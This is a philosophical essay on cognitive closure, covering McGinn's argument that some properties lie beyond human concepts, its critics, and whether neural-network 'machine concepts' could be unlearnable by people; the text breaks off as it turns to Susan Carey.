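# Cognitive Closure and Machine Concepts That Humans May Be Unable to Learn

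## What it means for a concept to be beyond human reach

A mind is cognitively closed to a concept if it cannot form that concept, however long it tries and however well it is taught. A dog, presumably, can never learn the concept of an electron. Philosophers have long asked whether some part of the world is beyond human understanding in the same way. People who study artificial neural networks now ask whether these programs might rely on distinctions that no person could ever learn, since the programs learn from data without anyone choosing the distinctions they use. The answer affects how well people can hope to understand machines more capable than themselves.

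Concepts are "the building blocks of thoughts", as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Concepts* (2005) puts it, and people use them to categorise things, make inferences, remember, learn and decide. A language can lack a word for something its speakers think about every day, so whether a concept is beyond human reach depends on whether a person could acquire it, not on whether a language has a word for it.

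### McGinn's definition

In *Can We Solve the Mind-Body Problem?* (1989), the philosopher Colin McGinn used the idea of cognitive closure to explain why the link between brain and consciousness seems baffling. He defined a type of mind M as cognitively closed to a property P exactly when "the concept-forming procedures at M's disposal cannot extend to a grasp" of P. Likewise, M is closed to a theory exactly when those procedures cannot extend to an understanding of it.

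Concept-forming procedures are the ways a mind gets new concepts. One human procedure, on an account McGinn tries out, is to extend something we can see by analogy. We would get the concept of a molecule, for example, by imagining much smaller objects of the same general kind as ordinary ones. Other minds might not have this procedure. McGinn imagines a mind built the way David Hume thought human minds were built, in which every idea copies something the senses have delivered. Such a mind could never think about atoms. It might still notice that the physical world needs explaining, and stay permanently puzzled because it is closed to the answer.

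Humans can't see most of the electromagnetic spectrum, but we have concepts of radio waves and X-rays. Since we can conceive of properties we can't perceive, McGinn's claim about humans requires an inability to conceive of a property, not just an inability to perceive it.

Closure is relative to a type of mind. A concept closed to rats may be open to monkeys, and one closed to monkeys may be open to humans. Because closure applies to types, one adult's failure to learn calculus doesn't show that calculus is closed to humans. McGinn also allows for absolute closure, where no possible mind could grasp the concept, but he thinks most closure is relative, as with arithmetic, which people can do and armadillos can't. Relative closure is the kind that matters for machines, because if a machine counts as a mind and really has a concept, that concept can't be closed to every mind.

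A property can be real even if some minds are closed to it. Electrons exist even though monkeys can't think about them. In *Against McGinn's Mysterianism*, even Demircioğlu (2016) agrees that if the world exists independently of our thinking about it, some of its features might be out of our reach. He adds that this establishes only a possibility, and doesn't tell us whether any such features exist or which ones they are.

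The obstacle also has to lie in the mind. Vlerick and Boudry (2017), in *Psychological Closure Does Not Entail Cognitive Closure*, give the example of regions beyond the edge of the visible universe. Nobody can observe them from here, and neither could an alien astronomer in our location, however intelligent. This isn't cognitive closure, because the obstacle is our location and the nature of the universe.

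### Three tests for having a concept

McGinn's definition depends on the word "grasp", but it is not obvious what grasping a concept requires. The classical answer was that you have a concept when you know its definition. Someone who has the concept of a bachelor, for example, knows that a bachelor is an unmarried man. But the Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy (1998) notes that philosophers have produced few successful definitions. Wittgenstein suggested that having a concept might instead mean understanding its role in thought.

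In practice, one can check whether a person can sort new cases correctly, draw inferences with the concept, and explain it to someone else.

People can often recognise instances of a concept without being able to explain it or work out what follows from it, and the reverse is also common. The offside rule in football is an example. Roughly, an attacker may not join in play if, at the moment a team-mate kicks the ball, he was in the opponents' half and nearer their goal line than both the ball and the second-last opponent. A girl who has watched matches for years can spot offside correctly, even in situations she has never seen before, but her only explanation is that the player was "too far up", which doesn't help a newcomer. She may also have no idea why defenders sometimes all step forward together just before a pass, although the reason follows from the rule. Her uncle, who has read the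 laws of the game but never watched any football, can explain offside to anyone and work out that defenders might step forward to trap an attacker offside, but he gets half the calls wrong when he watches a match.

A person may misjudge items in a moving picture but get them right when it is frozen, because their perception was too slow for the moving version. Failures are therefore hard to interpret, since a person can fail a test through slow perception, poor memory or bad teaching while having the concept or being able to acquire it.

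Defining concepts by the tests would be a mistake. In *Fodor on Concept Possession*, McGinn denies that concepts are abilities and thinks they are something more primitive. If he is right, passing the tests is evidence that someone has a concept, but it isn't what having the concept consists in. Experimenters can still use the tests, since they have to rely on this kind of evidence anyway.

Passing the sorting test merely by following a written procedure shouldn't count as grasping a concept. Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025) point out in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability* that every neural network has a trivial but complete explanation, the full record of the arithmetic it performs on a given input. A very patient clerk could do that arithmetic by hand and sort every new case exactly as the network does, with no idea what she was sorting. If that were enough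 for grasp, no concept that a computer can use would be closed to anybody. So grasping a concept means being able to sort new cases by it and to reason with it, in a way that goes beyond following a written procedure. Being able to explain the concept to others is good further evidence of grasp, but it can't be a requirement, or the girl with the sharp eye for offside would fail however well she came to reason about the game.

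A concept can be within human reach even if it never feels as though it makes sense. Vlerick and Boudry distinguish two problems that the word "understanding" tends to blur. In representational closure, people cannot produce a true theory of something at all. In psychological closure, they can never intuitively grasp the true theory, even if they can state it. They read McGinn's definition of cognitive closure as concerning the representational kind.

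### Unnamed, untaught, too large, closed

People who say a concept is "beyond us" can mean at least four things, and most examples that come to mind are not cases of cognitive closure.

A concept may simply lack a name. English has no single word for the Dutch *gezelligheid*, which Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim (2025), in *We Can't Understand AI Using our Existing Vocabulary*, explain as warmth, coziness and sometimes friendship in company. An English speaker can still learn the concept by spending a winter in Utrecht. Russian speakers have to choose between *goluboy* for lighter blue and *siniy* for darker blue. English speakers call both "blue" but can see the difference. Pierucci, Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues (2026), in *Xeno-Interpretability*, conclude that having a word and having a representation are separate matters. Hewitt and colleagues want researchers to coin new words for what they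 find inside machines, but they concede that people can also have a word for a concept without understanding it.

A concept may also be learnable but untaught. The learner then needs examples, explanation and practice, not just a new word. A five-year-old can't understand relativity theory, for example, but some five-year-olds will learn it when they are older. Sometimes nobody has learned the concept yet. Hewitt and colleagues describe chess concepts that researchers extracted from AlphaZero, a program that plays far better than any human, and then taught to four top grandmasters. They call these concepts "alien, but learnable", where "alien" just means unfamiliar.

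Size could also put a concept beyond reach. Suppose that the shortest statement of some distinction among proteins runs to a billion separate conditions, each of them easy. Someone who read one condition every ten seconds, without sleeping, would need more than three hundred years to finish, so no unaided person could hold such a concept. But Vlerick and Boudry don't count a lack of time or resources as closure, which requires that the thing be out of reach in principle. It is harder to say how much aids would help. A team with a good database could sort proteins by those billion conditions, but perhaps only in the way the clerk sorts, with nobody on the team grasping the distinction. McGinn says that a theory would be beyond us if it required us to transcend the finiteness of our capacities. So a concept would be closed to us if it were so large that no compression, notes or machinery could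 ever bring it within a finite mind's grasp, but not merely because it is too large for one lifetime.

The last kind is the closed concept, which no human could acquire whatever the time, teaching or aids. McGinn's claim is about closed concepts, and he stresses that the properties in his favourite examples are simple, so size is not the obstacle. A man born blind, he says, cannot grasp the concept of a visual experience of red. The man may know that ripe tomatoes are red and that red light has a longer wavelength than blue, and he could sort paint samples with a talking colour meter, but he lacks the concept of what seeing red is like. McGinn thinks humans are in the same position towards the experiences of an echolocating bat. More intelligence of the same sort would not help with the mind-body problem either. He writes that our descendants will remain stumped, however large their frontal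 lobes grow, as long as they form their concepts from perception and introspection as we do.

Much of the evidence that seems to suggest cognitive closure supports other conclusions. The lack of an English word for a concept, or a chess idea that every grandmaster had missed, is not by itself a reason to believe in closure.

### Machine concepts and features

A neural network turns an input, such as a picture or a sentence, into an output through many arithmetic steps. Training, rather than an engineer, sets the numbers that govern those steps, adjusting them little by little until the outputs are right. In the process, the network usually learns distinctions that nobody asked for. Ayonrinde and Jaburi cite work by Chris Olah and colleagues on InceptionV1, a network trained only to identify what a photograph shows. It had developed internal detectors for windows, wheels and car bodies, which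 it used to recognise cars.

A machine concept is a distinction that a trained model draws among its inputs and uses in computing its output. The word "uses" matters because a network's possible internal states can be divided up in an astronomical number of ways, and Pierucci and colleagues insist that most of these divisions are arbitrary and play no part in what the network computes. Ayonrinde and Jaburi adopt the philosopher Jacqueline Harding's three conditions for when a pattern of internal activity represents something. For a pattern to represent wheels in a network that recognises cars, it must first carry information about wheels, so that one could train a simple classifier to tell from the pattern whether a picture contains any. Second, the network must use that information, so that deleting it makes the network worse at recognising cars. Third, the pattern must be able to misrepresent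 a picture. If researchers insert it while the network is processing a picture without wheels, the network should become more likely to treat the picture as though it had some.

Interpretability is the study of what trained models represent and how they compute their outputs. Its basic unit is the feature, a pattern in a model's internal activity that researchers treat as representing one machine concept. At each step, the model's activity is a long list of numbers, which can be pictured as a point in a space with very many dimensions. A feature is often a direction in that space, and the point moves further along it the more strongly the concept is present. Pierucci and colleagues mention a direction linked to refusing requests. When researchers removed it from a language model, the model refused much less, and when they added it, the model refused more. Features can also have other shapes,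 such as the circle around which some models encode the days of the week.

Researchers can find a feature in a network, number it, switch it on and off and record the effects without being able to say what distinction it tracks. They can also label it too quickly. OpenAI found a single unit that tracked fairly well whether a text was positive or negative, and people called it the "sentiment neuron". Hewitt and colleagues would rather give the unit its own label, as a reminder that the machine's version of sentiment probably differs from ours in ways nobody has worked out yet.

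Ayonrinde and Jaburi put the relation between human and machine concepts in terms of sets. Let $C_M$ be the concepts that a machine understands and $C_H$ the concepts that its human interpreter understands. The overlap holds things like wheels. The remainder, $C_M \setminus C_H$, holds the machine concepts that humans lack. Within that remainder lies a smaller set, $C_A$, of alien concepts, which matter to the model's computation and which humans cannot be brought to understand:

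$$C_A \subset C_M \setminus C_H$$

The set of machine concepts that humans lack can shrink. When four grandmasters learned AlphaZero's ideas, those ideas became shared between human and machine, at least for those four people. An alien concept is one that humans would still lack however much they learned. Ayonrinde and Jaburi similarly note that a concept that is not "human-understood" today may still be "human-understandable". Pierucci and colleagues use the term xeno-representation for an internal distinction with no adequate human concept available. The term covers all the machine concepts that humans lack, so a xeno-representation could turn out to be learnable.

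Alien concepts are, in effect, concepts that are closed in McGinn's sense and that some machine uses. A closed concept need not be alien, since the concept of a bat's experience may be closed to us even if no machine has it. Ayonrinde and Jaburi also describe alien concepts as effectively untranslatable into human terms, which is a weaker condition than being unlearnable. Children learn their first concepts without translating them from anything, and an adult might learn a machine's concept from enough examples even if no sentence in her existing vocabulary captured it. The concept would be closed only if humans also failed to learn it this way, given every aid.

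### The two views

McGinn holds that human minds, like all other minds, have a fixed set of ways of forming concepts, and that there are real properties we can never form concepts of in these ways. The opposing view, the universality thesis, is that people can learn any concept that any mind can have, given enough time, training and external aids.

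## McGinn's argument that some properties are closed to us

McGinn thinks humans are closed to the property of the brain that makes it conscious. He writes in his 1989 paper that we know brain states cause experiences but have no idea how "technicolour phenomenology" could come from "soggy grey matter". Some philosophers had claimed that an ordinary property of the brain, such as the causal role its states play, explained consciousness. Others, such as Descartes, had appealed to something supernatural. McGinn thinks consciousness has a natural explanation that humans can't understand.

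He calls the missing property P, and he argues by elimination:

1. Some natural property of the brain, P, explains why the brain is conscious.
2. Introspection, our awareness of our own experiences, doesn't reveal P.
3. Perceiving the brain doesn't reveal P either.
4. No inference from what we perceive in the brain leads to P.
5. We have no other way to reach P, so we are cognitively closed to it.

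The argument fails if one of the first four steps is false, or if humans have some route to P that the list leaves out.

### Is there a property to find?

McGinn supports the first step by comparing consciousness with life. Living things came from inorganic matter, so some explanation of how must exist, whether or not anyone finds it. He thinks the same holds for consciousness, a later biological development. He rejects both miracles and the idea that brain states and experiences go together as a brute fact. He suspects that P is fairly simple, because consciousness appeared early in evolution and is common among animals, whereas language, which we understand somewhat better, came much later.

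The philosopher Jerry Fodor doubted that this was a substantial claim. Reviewing McGinn's book in the London Review of Books in 1991, he argued that our only substantive notion of explanation is explanation for us. He asked how consciousness having no explanation would differ from its having one that only God can understand. McGinn replied in a letter that P would belong to a science "radically discontinuous with any science we have available", and that something humans can't explain may still be perfectly natural. This seems right as far as it goes. Lightning is natural even though monkeys can't explain it. But we know that lightning has an explanation because we have it. For P, we have only a general conviction that nature contains no brute facts of this kind. Someone who thinks that the basic laws of physics simply hold, without further explanation, could say the same about laws linking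 brains to experiences.

Vlerick and Boudry suggest that the question itself may be confused. For example, nobody should expect a natural explanation of how an eternal soul enters and leaves a mortal body, because no such event occurs. McGinn's change of position on free will suggests that it is hard to tell a deep mystery from a confused question. In 1989 he denied that any hidden property reconciles free will with determinism, because he thought the concept of free will was incoherent. By 1993, in the book that Vlerick and Boudry criticise, he listed free will among the problems that have real answers humans can't reach.

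### Looking inward and looking at the brain

Few people dispute the second step. Someone with toothache is directly aware of the pain but not of how it depends on her nerves, and attending to the pain more closely won't show her this. McGinn thinks analysing the concept of pain won't help either. Some functionalists, who define a mental state by its causes and effects, think that analysis would be enough. McGinn answers that if our everyday concepts already contained the solution, it would be amazing that anyone ever saw a problem.

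McGinn adds a separate argument about bats, which *On Understanding a Theory on Conscious Experiences* reconstructs roughly as follows. Understanding a theory requires grasping all the concepts in it. The theory of how a bat's brain produces the experience of echolocation contains the concept of that experience. We could grasp that concept only by having such experiences, and we can't have them, so we can't understand the theory. The philosopher Robert Kirk objected that McGinn was requiring a theory to give people concepts of experience, which no theory could do. The paper replies that McGinn's argument doesn't require this, because the theory could explain the bat's experiences very well even if we couldn't understand it.

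In *The Brain and its Boundaries*, a review of McGinn's book, Daniel Dennett (1991) attacks the premises instead. He says it is "just assumed, not argued for" that humans can't conceive of a bat's experiences, or that a man born blind can't conceive of the experience of red. Even if McGinn is right about bats, we have concepts of our own experiences, so he needs the remaining steps of his argument to show that we are closed to the explanation of human consciousness.

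Anyone who looks into a living brain will see its shape, colour and texture, but not what its owner is experiencing. McGinn asks his readers to imagine a perceptible property of the brain that would make it clear how the brain produces experience, and he predicts that they will fail. He thinks they will fail because our senses present things laid out in space, and spatial properties are the wrong kind to explain consciousness. He contrasts consciousness with liquidity. We can understand how water flows because we can think of a large moving thing as made up of small moving things, but an experience of yellow doesn't seem to be made up of smaller things in that way.

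McGinn's argument relies heavily on how things seem. Dennett counted seven uses of "seem" in two crucial pages, each introducing a claim that he thinks a reader versed in cognitive science would challenge. He also argues that cognitive science is already developing the kind of concepts McGinn says we need, which describe the brain at the level of software rather than describing what an experience is like or what individual cells do. McGinn does discuss computation in the book, and Fodor's review in the London Review of Books quotes his conclusion that how the brain's computations could give rise to consciousness remains a mystery. Fodor, who had spent much of his career defending computational theories of thought, agreed with him on this point. In his view, progress in explaining how a brain could reason has only made it harder to see what reasoning has to do with consciousness.

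### What physics shows about inference

Even if P is imperceptible, it might be conceivable, since scientists form hypotheses about things they can't perceive. McGinn accepts this, so he needs the fourth step to show that hypotheses won't lead us to P. He relies on what he calls a principle of homogeneity, which is roughly that the concepts we infer from observations are of the same kind as the observations. He defends the principle in two ways.

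In his first defence, he suggests that we form theoretical concepts by analogy, as with molecules. If we always did this, studying a spatial brain would give us only more spatial concepts. But many concepts in physics don't fit this pattern. Electrons have spin, which is a form of angular momentum, but they aren't tiny rotating balls. A ball that small would have to turn so fast that its surface moved faster than light. The mathematical description of an electron's state also returns to its starting point only after two full turns. Curved spacetime isn't like a bent sheet either, since it needn't curve within a larger space. Its curvature is a matter of how the distances and times measured inside it relate to each other. Nineteenth-century physicists did try analogy with the electromagnetic field. They reasoned that light waves must travel through some material, as sound travels through air,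 but physicists eventually had to abandon the idea of such a material.

Physicists reached these concepts largely through mathematics and checked them by measurement. Comparisons with spinning tops and rubber sheets help beginners, who later have to unlearn part of what they learned from them. So people can form concepts that are very unlike anything they perceive.

McGinn's second defence, which doesn't rely on analogy, is that to explain a set of data we need only concepts that bear on those data. Every physical event in the brain has a physical explanation, so a neuroscientist never needs to mention consciousness to explain what she observes there. She therefore doesn't need the property that explains consciousness either, and nothing in her observations will lead her to it. The examples from physics don't refute this, because the concepts in them explained physical data. Spin helped to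 explain how magnets split a beam of atoms, and curved spacetime explained an oddity in the orbit of Mercury. These examples show that people can form concepts far removed from perception, but not that physical data can lead people to the property that explains consciousness.

But scientists who study consciousness have more than physical data. Suppose a surgeon stimulates a spot on a patient's visual cortex and the patient says she sees a yellow flash. The surgeon now wants to explain why that stimulation goes with that experience. McGinn says that we observe such correlations and that some theory must account for them, but he concludes at this step only that we couldn't arrive at P by "empirical studies of the brain alone". He also denies that a single faculty must reveal both ends of a connection for us to make sense of it, since we wouldn't demand this of a connection between something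 we touch and something we see. So why couldn't a theorist infer P from observations of the brain and reports of experience taken together?

McGinn comes closest to an answer in a footnote, where he says that concepts drawn from one side will never bridge the gap to the other. This may be true, but a new concept needn't come from either side. McGinn suggests another possible source. He says our mathematical concepts don't seem to depend on perception or introspection, and that a mind that thought about brains and experiences the way we think about numbers might solve the problem easily. He is thinking of God's mind, but humans already do mathematics, and they have used it to form concepts of matter that perception could never have supplied. He would have to show that they couldn't do the same for consciousness, and the paper doesn't. The fifth step, that we have no other route to P, therefore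 looks like the weakest part of the argument.

Vlerick and Boudry describe a later version of the argument, from McGinn's 1993 book, that relies less on the senses. According to this version, human minds understand things by breaking them into basic elements and finding the laws by which the elements combine, and conscious states aren't combinations of brain parts in this sense. Quantum mechanics poses a problem for this version too, because two entangled particles can have a definite joint state although neither has a definite state of its own. Full descriptions of each particle alone therefore leave out something about the pair. Physicists find this odd but routinely reason about it.

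### Baffled or closed?

Vlerick and Boudry's main objection is that McGinn gives the wrong sort of evidence. He concludes that people could never produce the true theory of consciousness, which would be representational closure. But his evidence, they say, is that people can't make intuitive sense of how a brain could be conscious. In the 1993 book he writes that "the head spins in theoretical disarray". This would at most establish psychological closure, and Vlerick and Boudry argue that people can be psychologically closed to a theory they possess. Their example is quantum superposition, in which, as they put it, a particle can be in two locations at once. Perhaps nobody will ever find this intuitive, but physicists can still use Schrödinger's equation to describe accurately how such particles behave.

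The objection weakens the third step most. McGinn rejects every perceptible property of the brain because we would still be baffled about how it could produce consciousness. But if a true theory can leave people permanently baffled, being baffled by a candidate is no reason to reject it. Vlerick and Boudry compare this bafflement to the Müller-Lyer illusion, in which two lines of equal length still look unequal after you have measured them.

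Arıkan Sandıkçıoğlu (2020) defends McGinn in *McGinn’in Bilişsel Kapalılık Tezinin Bir Değerlendirmesi*, an evaluation of his thesis written in Turkish. A seven-year-old who has just learned to read could read a book about Newton's physics, but it would be odd to say that the child thereby had cognitive access to what the theory describes. Understanding a theory also requires seeing how its statements explain and imply one another, and how they bear on what they are meant to explain. On this view, people who had the true theory of consciousness but couldn't grasp it would be like a child who knows every statement in relativity theory without seeing how they connect. McGinn could admit that this might happen and still say that we are closed to P.

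This is right about the child, who can't sort new cases or reason with what he has read. But the quantum physicist can work out what will happen in an experiment that nobody has run, find the mistake in a colleague's derivation, and say which of her results would survive if one assumption were false. She lacks only the feeling that the theory makes sense. Arıkan Sandıkçıoğlu first requires a thinker to see the connections within a theory, but later also requires "epistemic satisfaction", something like a eureka feeling. The physicist meets only the first requirement. If grasping a concept means being able to sort cases by it and reason with it, she grasps superposition, and a future scientist might grasp P in the same way, without epistemic satisfaction.

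Vlerick and Boudry overstate their case when they write as though McGinn appealed only to bafflement. His second defence of the inference step is about which concepts our data would give us reason to introduce, not how those concepts would feel. That defence has to be answered separately, by pointing to the other data that scientists have. Vlerick and Boudry acknowledge in a footnote that they have shown only that McGinn's argument for closure fails, not that the human mind is open to everything.

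### The argument from other species

One could reject all of McGinn's claims about consciousness and still suspect that humans are closed to something. McGinn writes that minds are biological products and, like bodies, are suited to some tasks and not to others. Rats and monkeys are each closed to things that humans can grasp, and it would be a remarkable coincidence if humans, the first species to wonder about its limits, had none.

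McGinn takes this picture from two other thinkers. The linguist Noam Chomsky divided the things that puzzle us into problems, which human minds are equipped to solve, and mysteries, which they aren't. He suggested that the causes of human behaviour might be a mystery. In Chomsky's view, our limits come from the same source as our abilities. The built-in faculty that lets children learn human languages also makes other possible languages unlearnable by that faculty. McGinn speculates, in the same spirit, that our talent for understanding matter in motion is what makes us bad at understanding consciousness. Fodor's term for the general idea is "epistemic boundedness". If the structure of a mind determines which thoughts it can have, then some truths may lie outside that range, however near at hand they are. (Fodor also had a puzzle about how anyone could learn a new concept at all, which is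 a separate matter.)

McGinn also asks whether we would believe someone who claimed that Cro-Magnon people could know everything. This is a poor example, because Cro-Magnons were members of our own species, and a Cro-Magnon baby brought up today would probably learn physics at school like anyone else. Cro-Magnon adults lacked thousands of years of other people's work. That doesn't show they were unable to learn the concepts that came from it, so McGinn's argument has to rest on other animals.

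Dennett thinks that other animals can't support McGinn's argument. A monkey can't understand the answer to a question about electrons, but it can't understand the question either. "The monkey isn't baffled, not even a little bit," Dennett writes. Humans do understand the questions about consciousness, which McGinn sets out rather well. So Dennett asks for a real example of a creature that definitely understands a question and definitely can't understand the answer. McGinn's paper doesn't provide one, because its mind built on Hume's principles is imaginary and the children it describes are puzzled only until they grow up.

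Dennett's second point starts from a view that Chomsky and Fodor share, that people can in principle understand all the infinitely many grammatical sentences of their language. Dennett asks why we couldn't then understand the sentences that best express the solution to the problem of consciousness. This assumes that some sentence of a human language expresses the solution. If humans are closed to P, they have no word that expresses the concept of P and can't define one using the words they have. They might invent a name for P, but that wouldn't give them the concept, just as plenty of people can parse "the electron has spin one-half" without having any concept of spin.

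Demircioğlu (2016), in *On an Argument from Analogy for the Possibility of Human Cognitive Closure*, replies that understanding a question about a property requires very little. Anyone who asks what physicists mean by "space-time" has asked a question about spacetime, even if she has no idea what it is. People who think we can never know what it is like to be a bat generally think we understand the question. So being able to ask about a property doesn't guarantee being able to grasp it. Demircioğlu also distinguishes closure that comes from lacking language from closure that doesn't. Neither rats nor monkeys have a language in which to ask questions, so if a monkey can grasp something that a rat can't, language doesn't explain the difference. Humans might also have limits that don't come from lacking language, and being able to ask questions wouldn't remove them.

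This answers Dennett's objection insofar as it shows that closure is possible, but it doesn't show how likely closure is. Humans, unlike monkeys, have language, mathematics and the habit of working things out on paper with other people. Defenders of the universality thesis think these differences remove the limits altogether. The comparison with monkeys can't settle whether they are right, because monkeys have none of these abilities. Despite his scorn, Dennett says he doesn't dispute "the possibility in principle" that some phenomena will always defy human understanding.

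### Why nobody can produce an example

McGinn says in a footnote that the mind-body problem demonstrates that properties beyond our concepts exist, "not merely that there could be" such properties. The gaps in his elimination argument are too large for it to show this. The argument does give us reason to take closed concepts seriously, but it offers only one candidate, which most of his critics don't accept.

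It would be unfair to ask McGinn for a clearer example of a closed concept, because he would have to explain it, and if we understood the explanation, the concept wouldn't be closed to us. The best anyone can do is describe the property from outside, as McGinn does when he calls P the property that makes the brain conscious. In *Cognitive Closure De Dicto and De Re*, McGinn (2021) points out that someone can believe that the tallest man in the world is over eight feet tall without having met him or knowing anything about him. Our thoughts about P are like that. We can give examples of concepts that are closed to monkeys only because we have those concepts and can watch monkeys fail to acquire them, and nobody is in that position with respect to us.

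A machine might detect a property that humans cannot grasp. Suppose a model sorts photographs of the retina into two groups that look the same to every eye specialist, and over the next ten years the people in one group have far more strokes. The model is evidently drawing a real distinction, even though no person can say what it is. Researchers could try to teach people the distinction using thousands of sorted photographs, magnified details and immediate feedback, then test them on photographs they hadn't seen. They could also ask the learners to predict how the model would sort an altered photograph.

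If one person grasped the distinction, it wouldn't be closed. If everyone failed by every method tried, while the model kept predicting strokes correctly, the case for closure would grow stronger, though a new method might still succeed. Nobody can run such a test on P, because if a philosopher claimed to have grasped it, we couldn't check her against known answers as we could with the photographs. Researchers would still need to find out why the learners had failed, since human eyes might be too weak to pick up the differences, or the model's distinction might be too large for anyone to learn.

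## The case that people can learn any concept

In its strongest form, the universality thesis is that any person without serious brain damage could learn any concept that a cleverer human, an alien or a machine might have. In a weaker version, only the most gifted people could learn some concepts. In another, humanity could use a concept that no single person grasped. Several arguments for the thesis support only a weaker version.

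### Deutsch on universal computers

The physicist David Deutsch, who founded the field of quantum computation, holds that people can learn any concept. *The Beginning of Infinity by David Deutsch*, a reader's notes on his 2011 book, quotes the view he was arguing against. The biologist John Haldane expected the universe to be "queerer than we can suppose". Richard Dawkins agreed, reasoning that our senses can't detect neutrinos and that we have no more reason to expect our brains to understand them.

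Deutsch (2019), in *Beyond Reward and Punishment*, answers in a few lines, which come to this:

1. All thinking is computation.
2. A universal computer can carry out any computation that any other computer can, given enough time and memory.
3. The human brain is a universal computer.
4. So the human brain can do any thinking that any other mind can, given enough time and memory.

He adds that technology can make up any difference in speed or memory.

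An adding machine can only add, while a laptop can do that and whatever any other laptop does. The laptop is universal because programmers can build every computation from its chip's small set of basic operations. Deutsch compares this to the way we write numbers. A system that needs a new symbol for each larger size of number can only write numbers up to some limit, but ten digits and a rule about position are enough to write every number.

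A person with a pencil and enough paper can follow any program, so in one sense the third step is plainly true. But she might understand no more than the clerk who does a network's arithmetic by hand. In John Searle's 1980 thought experiment, a man who knows no Chinese sits in a room with a rulebook in English. People outside pass in questions in Chinese. He looks up the shapes, copies out the ones the book prescribes, and passes back answers so good that the people outside take him for a fluent speaker, though he doesn't understand a word. Searle used the example to argue that computers don't understand language either, which is much more disputed. Some critics replied that the man and the rulebook together understand Chinese. Even if they are right, the man himself still doesn't understand it, and the universality thesis is about what a person can learn.

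Deutsch could reply that he never meant working through the alien's computation with pencil and paper. If a person's neurons ran the computation directly, as they run her own thoughts, she might have the alien's thought and not just manipulate symbols for it. But people can't choose what their neurons run. They can read, listen, practise and think, but these change the brain only in certain ways. Even if some arrangement of human neurons would hold the concept, learning might be unable to produce it.

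*A Mathematical Theory of Understanding* (2026) offers a simple way to state this gap. It models a mind as having rules, each of which adds a concept once the mind has certain others. Start with a set $K$ of known concepts, apply every rule whose requirements $K$ meets, and repeat until nothing new appears. Mathematicians call the result the closure of $K$, which is confusing here, because it contains everything the mind *can* reach:

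$$K \subseteq \mathrm{cl}(K), \qquad \mathrm{cl}(\mathrm{cl}(K)) = \mathrm{cl}(K)$$

The second formula means that once a mind has everything its rules can produce, applying them again adds nothing. Suppose a mind starts with *a* and *b*. One rule produces *c* from *a* and *b*, and another produces *d* from *c*, so the mind will reach *d*. But if the only rule for *f* requires *e*, and no rule produces *e*, the mind will never reach *f*, even with a faster brain and a bigger memory.

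Deutsch therefore needs a claim about how people learn as well as one about what brains can run. He takes the claim about learning from the philosopher Karl Popper, who held that people guess at explanations and criticise their guesses. Deutsch thinks any mind that creates explanations must work this way. *David Deutsch Eats Rationalism* quotes his conclusion that there can be "only one type of person: universal explainers". But a mind could guess freely and still never produce guesses of a certain kind, so we'd need a further reason to think that people can guess every explanation.

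In *David Deutsch*, an interview by Dwarkesh Patel, Deutsch responds to the astronomer Martin Rees, who thinks aliens might have concepts as far beyond us as quantum mechanics is beyond apes, because their brains have hardware that ours lack. Deutsch says any such hardware would just be another computer. He argues that an artificial device could work out which signals to send to the rest of the brain, and that a person fitted with it would gain the missing ability.

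This reply concedes a lot. In the same interview, Deutsch guesses that intricate changes to an ape's neurons could give it a fully human intellect. So if rebuilding the brain counts as an aid to learning, quantum mechanics isn't closed to apes either, and the difference Rees pointed to disappears. McGinn's definition concerns a type of mind with its own ways of forming concepts, so a surgeon who gave a brain different ways of forming concepts would have made a different type of mind.

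Patel also cited a survey in which more than a fifth of American adults couldn't do things like find the expiry date on a driving licence, and asked Deutsch whether they could learn quantum computing. Deutsch said yes, apart from people with damaged brains. He thinks the others are held back by their culture, what they already know, and what they want badly enough to work for. Some of his relatives quickly learned languages they had never wanted to speak when they had to emigrate. Patel answered that identical twins raised apart have very similar IQ scores, which seems to suggest that the cause is the brain rather than upbringing. Deutsch suggested that some unmeasured factor in how adults treat children could produce the same result. That may be true, but if he can always attribute a failure to learn to some unidentified cause in a person's upbringing, no failure could be evidence against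 his view.

### Tools and colleagues

Boudry, Vlerick and Edis (2020), in *The end of science?*, make a more cautious case from the history of science. They think McGinn and his allies are wrong to focus on what a single brain can do without help, because scientists have writing, mathematics, computers and each other. For example, no climate scientist could model the climate in her head, but she can do it with a computer and colleagues.

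They imagine alien anthropologists who visit Earth 40,000 years ago. The aliens note that human brains evolved among slow, medium-sized objects in weak gravity, and conclude that humans will never understand curved spacetime. The aliens would have been wrong, for the same reason that McGinn's Cro-Magnon case was a poor example.

People have extended their understanding partly by building one metaphor on another. Newton explained how a planet can keep circling the sun by imagining a cannonball fired from a very high mountain. Once people were used to orbits, Ernest Rutherford could use the solar system to explain the atom, with electrons circling a nucleus. Physics students still begin with Rutherford's atom, learn where it fails, and move on to Niels Bohr's improved version. By the time they learn where that fails too, they have a reason to want the quantum theory that replaced both. Beginners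 in quantum mechanics have to trust the mathematics even for trivial results, but experts can often sense that an answer is wrong before they find the mistake. So people may gradually get a feel for theories that once seemed permanently baffling. Boudry and colleagues expect that if human understanding has a limit, progress will become steadily harder as people approach it rather than stop suddenly.

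Boudry and colleagues also argue that anyone who calls a problem closed must show that no possible combination of tools would help, including tools that nobody has invented yet. This is a fair demand to make of McGinn, who says that people will never solve the mind-body problem. But someone who holds the universality thesis must likewise show that, for every concept, some combination would work. An endless supply of new combinations doesn't show this, just as an endless list of even numbers never includes seven. Boudry and colleagues make a weaker claim, that pessimism is premature, and accept that people may never fully represent some parts of reality.

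Colleagues are the hardest of these aids to assess. Boudry et al. write that the scientific community understands everything involved in discovering the Higgs boson, though probably no single scientist does. They cite Dennett, who thinks it is mere prejudice to suppose that only individuals understand things.

Yet thousands of physicists understand the concept of the Higgs boson, even though none of them knows every detail of the experiment, from the magnets to the software that sifts the collisions. Each part has someone who understands it and can explain it to the others as far as they need. The group knows more than any one member, but this doesn't give it a concept that every member lacks.

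A team might sort proteins from a database without any member grasping the distinction the team is drawing. Similarly, a thousand laboratories might each maintain one piece of a theory of the cell. The combined theory might correctly predict how any new drug would act, even though nobody could explain even one of its predictions.

Boudry and colleagues allow that "eventually no-one at all" may be able to understand some theories. Humanity would still have escaped representational closure, since it would possess the true theory. But if no amount of training could have enabled any one person to understand that theory, the full universality thesis would be false.

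### From counting words to numbers

The psychologist Susan Carey offers a step-by-step account of how a mind might get a concept it couldn't have built from the ones it already had. Her main example is how children learn what number words mean.

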